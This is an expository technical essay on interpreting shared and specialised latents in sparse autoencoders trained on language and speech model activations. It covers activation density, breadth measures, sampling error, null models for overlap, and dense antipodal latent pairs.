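# Interpreting shared and specialised features in sparse autoencoders

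## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and what "shared" and "specialised" mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the long list of numbers that represents a word at some point in a language model's computation, and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few parts from a large stock. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can recognise, such as a percent sign, legal prose or the name of a city. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work in the 1990s, when neuroscientists broke natural images into sparse parts and compared those parts with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Since 2023, sparse autoencoders have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour.

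Two large evaluations in 2025 found that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at detecting or steering a concept that the user names in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept those results but argue that sparse autoencoders are still strong when nobody knows beforehand which concepts matter. Sorting a large set of features into shared and specialised ones is exploratory work of that kind. It also needs more checking than most, because there is no list of correct answers to check the results against.

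### Activations, superposition and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, the list has 768 entries. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus all the outputs added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The activation given to an autoencoder is usually the residual stream at one token and one layer, or the MLP output there.

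The individual entries of such a vector are hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is something the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more directions than that, some must overlap, and a reading along one of them also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

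Superposition works when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough dimensions for every feature.

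Sparse autoencoders also assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature is a direction in activation space and that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. The strong version applies this to all features a network uses, the weak version only to some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. They consider the weak version very hard to refute, and they show that whether a feature looks linear can depend heavily on how the analyst defines it. For example, linear classifiers applied to the activations of a model trained on moves of the board game Othello could tell black stones from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. An autoencoder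 can represent features only as directions, so where the network uses a circle, the best one can expect is a cluster of directions that together trace it.

### The autoencoder and its training

In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers $f(x)$, and that list into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

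$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is one latent. Its encoder direction, taken from $W_{enc}$, decides when it fires; its decoder direction, one column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$, is what it adds to the reconstruction. The second equation is therefore the same as

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, so it can respond to one direction in the input and write a different one to the reconstruction. All the latents together form the dictionary, though *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that some authors use the word for the decoder matrix. A latent is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero, and the L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

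L0, the number of latents active at a time, is small relative to the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. The autoencoders in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens of thousands of latents or more, with hundreds active at a time.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

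The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that never fire. The loss does not measure interpretability, so if the latents turn out to be interpretable, that is a by-product of optimising for accurate reconstruction and sparsity together.

A toy case with three dimensions shows the machinery at work. Let a general latent, "dog", have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a specific one, "labrador", the direction (0, 0, 1). At the token "labrador" the activation is 3 times the first plus 1.5 times the second:

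$$x = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1.5\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.5)$$

The ideal code for this token is 3 for "dog", 1.5 for "labrador" and zero for every other latent. Two latents are active, and that pair is the token's signature, the name that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give to the set of latents active on an input. Now suppose that the encoder directions equal the decoder directions and the biases are zero. The encoder multiplies $x$ with each direction and gets exactly 3 and 1.5. But the dictionary also holds a latent for court citations, with direction (0, 0.6, −0.8), and for that one it gets 0.24. Nothing in the text concerns a court. The 0.24 is interference, and the activation function $\sigma$ has to remove it. Four designs are common:

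- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of all activations to the loss, so that training learns biases low enough to silence weak responses such as the 0.24.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest; with $k = 2$ the example comes out right, and with $k = 3$ the court citation returns.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one; after training, one fixed threshold for all latents takes over.
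- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes any value above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 would delete the 0.24 and leave the 3 and the 1.5 as they are.

The L1 penalty is a substitute for penalising the number of active latents, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty reduces wanted activations along with unwanted ones, an effect Barez and colleagues describe as shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the values that minimise the loss in the example fall from 3 and 1.5 to 2.9 and 1.4. Training must also hold every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the directions correspondingly longer.

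TopK avoids shrinkage, but it fixes the number of active latents. Bolik and colleagues note that a new latent can then turn on only if another turns off. Whether the code for "yellow shovel" contains the code for "shovel" can therefore depend on which design produced the codes.

### Four meanings of "shared"

Researchers call a latent shared, general or common on four different grounds, and often do not say which.

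In the simplest sense, a latent is shared if it fires often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense when it is active on more than a tenth of tokens. Among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found some that track a token's distance from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Position matters in text on any subject, so these latents fire often and across subjects.

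Latents that fire on a broad range of inputs usually fire often, but not always. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, for those specific to one of 15 languages, and found 540. They required a latent to be active on more than 10 per cent of the language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its text samples, and to be active less than half as often in every other language. This criterion allows some activity in other languages, but suppose a latent fires on 30 per cent of Thai tokens and on nothing else. It is dense in Thai text, but in a corpus with equal amounts of all 15 languages its density is 2 per cent, which is not dense by the threshold of Sun and colleagues. A latent's density therefore depends on the corpus. Conversely,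 a latent for the percent sign fires in text about medicine, finance and sport, but on very few tokens.

Latents can also be general or specific relative to each other, as in a hierarchy. "Dog" is more general than "labrador", whose presence implies it, and more specific than "animal". The more general latent, or parent, can still be rare. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain characters, which was replaced in a larger dictionary by three narrower latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Hardly any ordinary prose contains base64, so the original latent is specialised by frequency and by breadth, but it is more general than the three that replaced it. A parent feature must be present at least as often as any of its children, but a parent latent can fire less often than its child because of absorption, in which the child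 fires and the parent doesn't.

The fourth ground is reappearance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call a latent "shared" when an autoencoder trained from another random seed contains a close match for it, whatever the latent responds to. "Reproduced" is a less confusing word. Latents that fire more often tend to be reproduced, and those that fired most often in their experiment mostly had a match in all eight other runs. But a considerable number of unmatched latents fired more often than matched ones. A related sense is sharing between two models, which researchers look for by training a single dictionary on the activations of both.

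Depending on the sense of "shared", a latent that is not shared may fire rarely, fire on a narrow kind of input, be a child in a hierarchy, or be an orphan (Paulo and Belrose's word for a latent without a match). None of these properties implies another. "Shared" is best kept for latents that fire often and across many kinds of input, and "specialised" for latents that fire on only a narrow kind, with separate words for hierarchy and reproduction.

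### Why a latent is not a feature

Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for a concept the model really uses and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. This usage is far from standard. Peng and colleagues define a feature as the activation of a single latent. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses the word to mean a column of the decoder. Barez and colleagues require a feature to have some causal effect on what the model does. The claim that a model "has 30 features for dogs" can therefore mean only that one autoencoder has 30 latents active on text about dogs.

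The difference matters because the training objective is one of several possible sources of a pattern among latents. In the toy case, a single latent pointing along (1.8, 2.4, 1.5) would also reconstruct the token perfectly. Its activation would be 3.35, against a total of 4.5 for "dog" and "labrador" together, so the L1 penalty favours it. TopK favours it too, because it uses one place instead of two. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with colours and shapes. A small dictionary might hold three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can hold nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Because the sparsity objective can produce a "blue square" latent, an analyst who finds one cannot conclude that the network treats blue squares as a unit. Reconstruction error cannot resolve this, as both dictionaries reconstruct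 equally well. Barez and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability: where directions overlap heavily, several sparse codes can produce the same activation, and the training objective does not favour the true one.

Structure can also come from the data. In some models, the months of the year form an ordered ring. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), such rings can emerge when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features in a way that preserves regularities in the text, so a ring does not by itself show that the network uses a circular representation for calculation.

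Some patterns do recur across autoencoders. Sun and colleagues took the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, erased the directions they span from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents. Erasing the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents had no comparable effect, and the result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. This is good evidence that density is not just an accident of training the autoencoder. However, the experiment doesn't show whether density comes from the network or the data, because activations depend on both the model's weights and its input text.

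These ambiguities determine the order of work. The analyst first measures the frequency and breadth of each latent, which doesn't require knowing what it means. The analyst then interprets the latents at both ends of the scale, and uses their meanings to relate general latents to specific ones and to test whether two latents combine as expected from their separate meanings. Next, the analyst runs the same measurements on baselines. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence on its own. Finally, the analyst repeats the whole procedure with another seed and another model.

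## Measuring how often and how widely each latent fires

To measure frequency and breadth, the analyst runs the model on a corpus, encodes the activation at every token and records which latents are active. This record gives each latent's activation density. If the corpus is labelled by domain, language or another category of interest, the record also gives the latent's breadth, which is how evenly it fires across those categories.

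### Activation density

Over $N$ tokens, the density of latent $i$ is the number of tokens on which it is active, divided by $N$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f_i(x_n) > 0]$$

The densities of all latents in a dictionary add up to its L0, because both count the same firings. The autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B have 131,072 latents per layer, of which 32 can be active on a token, so the average density is about 0.00024. A latent with a density of 0.1, the usual threshold for a dense latent, fires about 400 times as often as the average one, and at most 320 latents in a layer can reach that threshold. With an L0 of 100, up to 1,000 could. Counts of dense latents are therefore hard to compare between autoencoders with different L0s.

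Most latents probably fire much less often than the average latent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, by default makes the firing probability of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the thousandth feature is about a thousand times rarer than the first. The paper's justification for this assumption is that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. If it is roughly right, many latents will fire only a few times in any corpus of practical size.

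Density alone doesn't show what a latent responds to. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), many highly active latents respond to punctuation, formatting or broad discourse patterns, and have little to do with a text's subject. A low density can also understate how common a feature is, because absorption can stop a general latent from firing on tokens where its feature is present.

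### Breadth as a comparison of firing rates

To measure breadth, the analyst computes a separate density for each domain $k$, the conditional firing probability $p_i^k = P(f_i > 0 \mid k)$. Raw counts can mislead because corpora are rarely balanced across domains. For example, English accounts for 74 per cent of the documents in the sample on which the Llama autoencoders were trained. If English also made up 74 per cent of a corpus's tokens, a latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens in every language would have 74 per cent of its firings in English, and would wrongly appear to specialise in English.

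The rates can then be reduced to one number. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $q_i^k$ that add up to 1, and the entropy of those shares is

$$H_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \ln q_i^k$$

It is zero if the latent fires in only one domain, and $\ln K$ if it fires equally often in all $K$. Raising $e$ to the power $H_i$ turns the entropy into an effective number of domains. An alternative is to compare each rate with the highest one and count the domains that reach some percentage $T$ of it. The two methods can disagree, as four invented latents in a corpus of 15 languages show:

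| Firing rates | Entropy | Effective number of languages | Languages that count at $T = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in Thai, 1% in each of the others | 1.47 | 4.3 | Thai |
| 12% in four languages, 0% in the others | 1.39 | 4.0 | all four |
| 30% in Thai, 14% in Vietnamese, 0% in the others | 0.63 | 1.9 | Thai |
| 1% in every language | 2.71 | 15 | all 15 |

The latent in the top row is slightly less specific by entropy than the one below it, because 14 small rates add up, but the ratio clearly classifies it as a Thai latent. The ratio has a weakness in the third row, where a "Thai" latent fires on one Vietnamese token in seven. Lowering $T$ to 25 would reclassify that latent as shared between the two languages, so a lower $T$ is the stricter test of specificity. Both measures also ignore how often a latent fires overall. A latent with rates of 0.03 per cent in Thai and 0.001 per cent elsewhere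 gets the same scores as the one in the top row, so breadth must be used with a minimum density.

Breadth can also mean the variety of tokens on which a latent fires, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures as entropy. A latent for the percent sign would score near zero, even though it fires in text on many subjects. A latent for court proceedings might fire on hundreds of different words in a single domain. Because a latent can be broad in vocabulary but narrow in subject matter, or the reverse, it is worth reporting which measure a claim uses. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the small model Pythia-70M. The latents classed as new relative to a reference autoencoder had a median token entropy of 7.8 to 8.0 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 220 to 256 tokens.

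### Latents specific to one language

SAE-LAPE, the method of Andrylie and colleagues, combines a density floor with the ratio. It adapts a technique for finding language-specific neurons. That technique ignored firing probabilities below the 95th percentile, which was 0.505 for the neurons of Llama 2 70B. For autoencoder latents the cut-off falls to 0.0007, or about one token in 1,400, and excludes almost nothing.

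The replacement uses the two thresholds described earlier, which require a latent to fire on at least 10 per cent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its text samples. The samples average about 40 tokens, and a latent that fired independently on a tenth of tokens would fire in 98.5 per cent of samples of that length. The second threshold therefore has little effect on latents that fire evenly through a language. It removes latents whose firing is concentrated in some samples, such as one that fires on 40 per cent of tokens in a quarter of the samples and never in the rest. The ratio, with $T = 50$, then determines which languages count.

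Andrylie and colleagues ran this on 1,000 to 3,000 samples per language, or roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. In addition to the 540 latents specific to one language, they found 503 shared by two or more. The language-specific latents and those shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more are concentrated in the early and middle layers. Together, these latents make up 0.05 per cent of the two million searched, so the layer pattern holds for latents that fire often within a language but may not hold for rarer ones.

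The selected latents also distinguish languages in new text. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of passages from another dataset by counting which language's latents were active most often. Their method performed nearly as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. It misidentified a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian, partly because the sentence contained Russian names and Cyrillic script, and perhaps also because the dictionaries have 26 Russian-specific latents and only 13 German ones.

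The number of language-specific latents found for each language depends partly on the threshold. English and the other languages that dominate the autoencoders' training data have fewer than the rest. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English latents may be more fine-grained and so not always dense. If so, a language that the dictionary divides more finely will seem to have fewer latents of its own, because the narrower latents fall below the 10 per cent threshold.

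Counting firings also ignores their strength. One latent that counts as Turkish fires more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages, and one that counts as Japanese is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Conversely, an analyst who looks only at the top examples can mistake a broad latent for a very narrow one. A Thai latent is labelled as recognising the word "Thailand", but it passed the filter, so it must be active in at least 98 per cent of samples in some language, and the label can describe only its strongest activations.

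### A group of latents for informal language

A latent can be shared along one axis and specialised along another. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for latents that respond to slang whatever the language. They collected 8,621 uses of words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. They then encoded the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, at the tokens of those words only, and scored each of 131,072 latents by a difference in conditional firing rates:

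$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{slang}} - p_i^{\text{literal}}$$

Because the same words appear in both conditions, a latent that merely recognises the word scores near zero.

Kialy and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring latents in each language and looked for a common core that appeared on all three lists. At layer 9, the common core had 9 latents, and 209 others appeared on only one list. At layer 20, the counts were 10 and 210. There was no single informal-register latent. To estimate chance overlap, they shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and repeated the ranking. The shuffled data gave 0.74 common latents on average and never more than 7.

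A difference in rates favours latents that fire often. At layer 20, the top latent for Hebrew fires on 51.7 per cent of slang tokens and 29.6 per cent of literal ones, a difference of 22.1 points. The runner-up fires on 24.0 per cent of slang tokens and 2.8 per cent of literal ones, a difference of 21.2 points. But the runner-up is almost nine times as likely to fire on a slang token as on a literal one, while the top latent is less than twice as likely. Of the two, only the runner-up belongs to the common core. For a separate test of how well single latents detect slang, Kialy and colleagues kept only those that fired on at least 5 per cent of slang tokens and at least 10 times in all. With 5,256 slang tokens, the 5 per cent rule already requires 263 firings, so the minimum of 10 had no effect.

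The main weakness is the small vocabulary. Five words account for 78.5 per cent of the Hebrew slang uses, and the most common one accounts for 26.6 per cent. A latent that fired only on the slang sense of that word could score about 27 points, more than any latent did in Hebrew at layer 20. Requiring a high rank in all three languages helps, but "fire" is a slang term in all three word lists, so a latent that fired only on that metaphor could still enter the core.

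A second experiment eases this worry. Kialy and colleagues added the average decoder direction of the ten core latents from layer 20 to the model's activations while it completed neutral openings such as "I think that". As they increased the amount, the text became less formal in all nine languages they tried, including six that were not used to select the latents. The correlations between the amount added and formality ranged from −0.33 to −0.51. Sets of ten random latents, tested in English and German, had almost no effect. As a group, the core latents seem to be shared across languages and specialised for casual speech, though individual latents may not be.

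### Speech, music and environmental sound

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *AudioSAE* to two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, which produce activations in 20-millisecond frames. Each of their dictionaries has 6,144 latents, with 50 active per frame on average. For speech, music and environmental sound, they measured the share of frames on which each latent is active and the share of recordings in which it fires at least once. They assigned a latent to the domain where its rate was highest if that rate exceeded the others by a fixed margin. The smallest margins they used were 4 percentage points for frames and 30 for recordings.

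At the recording level, roughly 20 to 28 per cent of Whisper's latents were specialised for music, with a peak around layer 5. The share specialised for speech peaked at about 13 per cent in the middle layers and fell to a few per cent by layer 7. At the frame level, the speech share rose from about 2 per cent in layer 6 to about 3.5 per cent in layer 7. Aparin and colleagues infer that some layers encode speech more locally.

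The margins exclude rare latents, even perfectly specific ones. The average latent fires on 0.8 per cent of frames. A latent that fired on 3 per cent of speech frames and never on anything else would be nearly four times as active as the average, but it would still miss the 4-point margin. The frame-level shares are therefore better read as shares of latents that are both frequent and specialised. The ratio in SAE-LAPE does not have this bias, although its density floor excludes rare latents even more strictly.

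Recording-level rates also depend on recording length. If a latent fires independently on 0.8 per cent of frames, it will fire in 55 per cent of two-second clips and 98 per cent of ten-second clips. This 43-point gap exceeds the 30-point margin, so a latent that fires on the same share of frames in two domains could count as specialised for the domain with longer recordings. Real firings come in runs, which changes the size of the effect, but cutting all recordings to the same length would remove it.

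Almost no latents were specific to environmental sound, because nearly all sound latents were also music latents. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to sound latents that fire more often on music than on sound. Their procedure probably contributes, because it compares the domains in pairs as well as all together. A latent that fires on everything except speech is therefore labelled a sound latent in one comparison with speech and a music latent in the other, although "non-speech" would describe it better. They also label the domains inconsistently, counting recordings from the DEMAND dataset as sound when describing the training data and as speech in the domain analysis.

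### Sampling error for rare latents

A latent with a density of 0.00001 fires about 10 times in a million tokens. If the firings are independent, the standard error of that count is about 3, the square root of 10, so another million tokens could easily produce 6 firings or 14. Reducing the error to a tenth of the density takes about 100 firings, or 10 million tokens. In the language corpora of Andrylie and colleagues, such a latent would be expected to fire at most about once per language. A latent at their 10 per cent floor fires at least 4,000 times, so its measured rate is reliable.

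Firings are seldom independent, though. A latent for a rare topic may fire ten times because two documents mention the topic five times each. If the corpus has ten domains of equal size and the latent has no preference among them, both documents will come from the same domain one time in ten. The latent then has an entropy of zero and looks perfectly specialised. Treating the ten firings as independent would put the probability of this at one in a billion. Among 10,000 such latents, about 1,000 would seem to belong to a single domain by chance.

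The number of distinct documents is therefore a better guide than the number of firings. The expected number of false specialists would drop to 100 if each latent fired in three documents, and to 1 if each fired in five. Vocabulary measures need the same caution, because the token entropy of ten firings cannot exceed 3.3 bits, even if each firing is on a different token. A latent that rare will always seem to have a narrower vocabulary than a common latent with an entropy of 8 bits.

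Shuffling gives a more general test. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) compares the entropy of features across domains with the values obtained after shuffling the domain labels 100 times. For text, the labels should be shuffled between whole documents to preserve the clustering. The latent with two documents would then get an entropy of zero in about a tenth of the shuffles, so a zero would correctly be treated as unremarkable. However, 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value much below 0.01, and at that level some 100 of 10,000 latents would pass by chance. A dictionary of that size needs more shuffles and a correction for multiple tests. A check that takes less computation, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* includes for firing rates, is to compute the measure separately on two halves of the data. This split should also keep documents whole.

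### Chance levels for overlap

Some studies compare the sets of latents active in different domains rather than individual latents. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It can be high for reasons unrelated to shared meaning.

Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, studied a system in which two models that process images and text exchange vectors instead of words. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the messages from nine sets of test questions. Only 50 latents ever fired, and the sets active in different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.906. This is weak evidence of a common vocabulary for mathematics, medicine and programming, because large sets drawn from only 50 latents overlap heavily by chance. Two random sets of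 45 share 40.5 latents on average and cover 49.5 between them, a similarity of about 0.82. For random sets of 48, the figure is 0.92, higher than the one observed.

The comparison therefore needs a size-matched null, with random sets of the same sizes as the real ones. Wu and Zhu call for one but don't give the number of latents active in each task. Readers can't work out the sizes from the similarities either, because two of the 36 pairs of tasks have a value of 0.901, which no two subsets of a set of 50 latents can produce. The calculation must have involved something more than such subsets.

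Unequal sample sizes also complicate the comparison. A latent enters a task's set if it fires even once, so tasks with more messages tend to have larger sets. The lowest similarity, 0.878, is between a task with 1,800 messages and one with 90. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because another task with 90 messages shows no such drop. Drawing the same number of messages from each task would show how much sample size matters. Reassigning messages to tasks at random would test whether the tasks differ at all. If real tasks overlap less than shuffled ones, some latents are specialised.

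When firing rates vary widely across latents, as they do in most dictionaries, a fair null for overlap has to preserve those rates as well as the sizes of the sets. Three random lists of 100 latents from a dictionary of 131,072 would share 0.00006 latents on average, so even one slang latent common to English, Hebrew and Russian would seem very surprising. But when Kialy and colleagues shuffled their labels, the lists shared 0.74 latents on average, more than ten thousand times as many. Their shuffle preserved each latent's overall firing rate, and latents that fire often are more likely to show a large difference by chance in any language.

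## Interpreting the latents that fire most often

When TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders came into use in 2024, their developers noticed that both tend to have more dense latents, which fire often, than some alternatives, and that these latents were harder to interpret than rarer ones. Many researchers suspected a fault in the training. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's researchers often assumed that dense latents were noise or background activity.

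A dense latent that we can't interpret is a bigger problem than a rare one. A latent with a density of 0.3 helps reconstruct the activations for 30% of tokens, so if we can't interpret it, our explanation of nearly every sentence is incomplete. Some researchers have tried to eliminate dense latents by changing how the autoencoder is trained, while others argue that these latents reflect something in the network and need to be interpreted.

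### Penalising high density

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the problem in 2025 to the sparsity penalty. Their JumpReLU autoencoders penalise L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable one. Because L0 is the sum of all densities, one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than those 500 do, training keeps it. TopK has the same limitation, because it fixes the number of active latents but not how the firings are spread across the dictionary.

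Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. In the notation used here, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(\rho_i + \frac{\rho_i^2}{\rho_0}\right)$$

where $\rho_0$ is the density at which the added term equals the ordinary one. Suppose $\rho_0$ is 0.1. The latent that fires on half of all tokens now costs 3, and the 500 rare latents together cost 0.505. Rare latents are almost unaffected, which is why the penalty keeps the ordinary term as well. A penalty on the square alone would put too little pressure on rare latents and push all densities towards the average.

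Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The new penalty removed most high-density latents and left the rest of the distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty, but compared well with TopK.

Whether the remaining latents were easier to interpret depends on how one averages their scores. Smith and colleagues used an auto-interpretation score. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly, moderately or not at all, and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. Researchers usually report the mean over all latents, which hides a few dense latents with low scores. In an invented dictionary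 where 9,900 latents have a density of 0.001 and a score of 0.9, and 100 have a density of 0.5 and a score of 0.1, the plain mean is 0.89. The mean weighted by density is 0.23, because 50 of the roughly 60 latents active on an average token score only 0.1.

The plain means showed no clear pattern across designs. On the weighted means, the new penalty tended to beat the ordinary one, although the Gated autoencoder did best at low L0. In nearly all the autoencoders, the weighted score fell as L0 rose, but with the new penalty it began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no explanation for this rise. Denser latents scored worse at every level of sparsity, with or without the new penalty, though some latents in the autoencoders trained with it were both dense and interpretable.

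A better score doesn't prove that the penalty has removed anything spurious. Training could replace a latent of density 0.5 with five latents of density 0.1 that share its direction and divide its tokens among them. The reconstruction would be identical and the penalty would fall from 3 to 1, but the five new latents might be no more meaningful than the old one. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also doubt whether dense latents should be removed, since some may represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet.

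*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* presents a penalty on latents that fire often. A reader objected in the comments that these latents may be the axes of a subspace that the network uses all the time. If so, splitting them would take the dictionary further from the network's features, even if interpretability scores went up. One of the developers replied that something like this was quite plausible, and that the team was offering the penalty as an idea and wasn't sure of it as a method.

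It is also unclear how much the problem depends on the type of penalty. In the discussion thread *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, a developer of JumpReLU autoencoders guessed that an L1 penalty would eliminate the frequent latents, but the team had not checked.

### The ablate-and-retrain test

If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, it should produce new ones after the analyst has removed everything the old ones represented. Sun and colleagues tested this prediction on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from a billion tokens and measured its latents' densities on 100 million tokens of other text. They then set to zero each activation's component in the subspace that the dense latents span. That subspace contains every weighted sum of the latents' directions, so a retrained autoencoder could not recover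 the old latents in a rotated form. Few dense latents appeared after retraining at either dictionary size tested, while many appeared in the control, which erased the span of an equal number of non-dense latents. In a related check, the number of dense latents levelled off within the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't remove them.

These results do not rule out the training objective as a contributing cause. Frequently firing latents may require both a subspace that is active on most tokens and an objective that tolerates high densities. In that case, both Smith and colleagues' claim about the penalty and Sun and colleagues' claim about the network would be correct.

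The control also matches only the number of erased directions, and dense latents probably account for much more of the variation in the activations than an equal number of rare ones. A tighter control would erase other directions with the same total variance, to test whether the effect is specific to the dense subspace.

### Two latents for one signed line

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose members point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent $i$:

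$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot\cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

Here $e$ is an encoder direction and $d$ is a decoder direction. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two latents with an encoder cosine of −0.97 and a decoder cosine of −0.96 have a score of 0.93, the product of the two cosines. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both cosines would be close to 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the score approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

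The score rises with density, and most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those with density above 0.3. The pattern also appears in GPT-2 Small, at an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

The pairs make sense because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose the network stores a quantity $c$ along a direction $v$, and $c$ runs from −3 near the start of a sentence to 3 near its end. A latent with decoder direction $v$ can represent only the positive half. A partner with direction $-v$ supplies the rest:

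$$\max(c, 0)\,v + \max(-c, 0)\,(-v) = c\,v$$

At most one latent in a pair fires on any token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, found that this is also true of real pairs.

A single latent could replace the pair if its activation were $c + 3$ and the decoder bias subtracted the extra 3, but it would fire on nearly every token. If $c is spread evenly, its average activation would also be 3, compared with a total of 1.5 for the pair. A pair with thresholds can also be inactive when $c$ is close to zero. Both L1 and L0 penalties therefore favour the pair, although it uses one more latent in the dictionary.

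Each latent in a pair represents only half of a variable. If each fires on 40 per cent of tokens, the line they share is in use on 80 per cent. An analyst who reads only one latent might describe it as "late in the sentence" and miss that the other represents the early part of the same scale.

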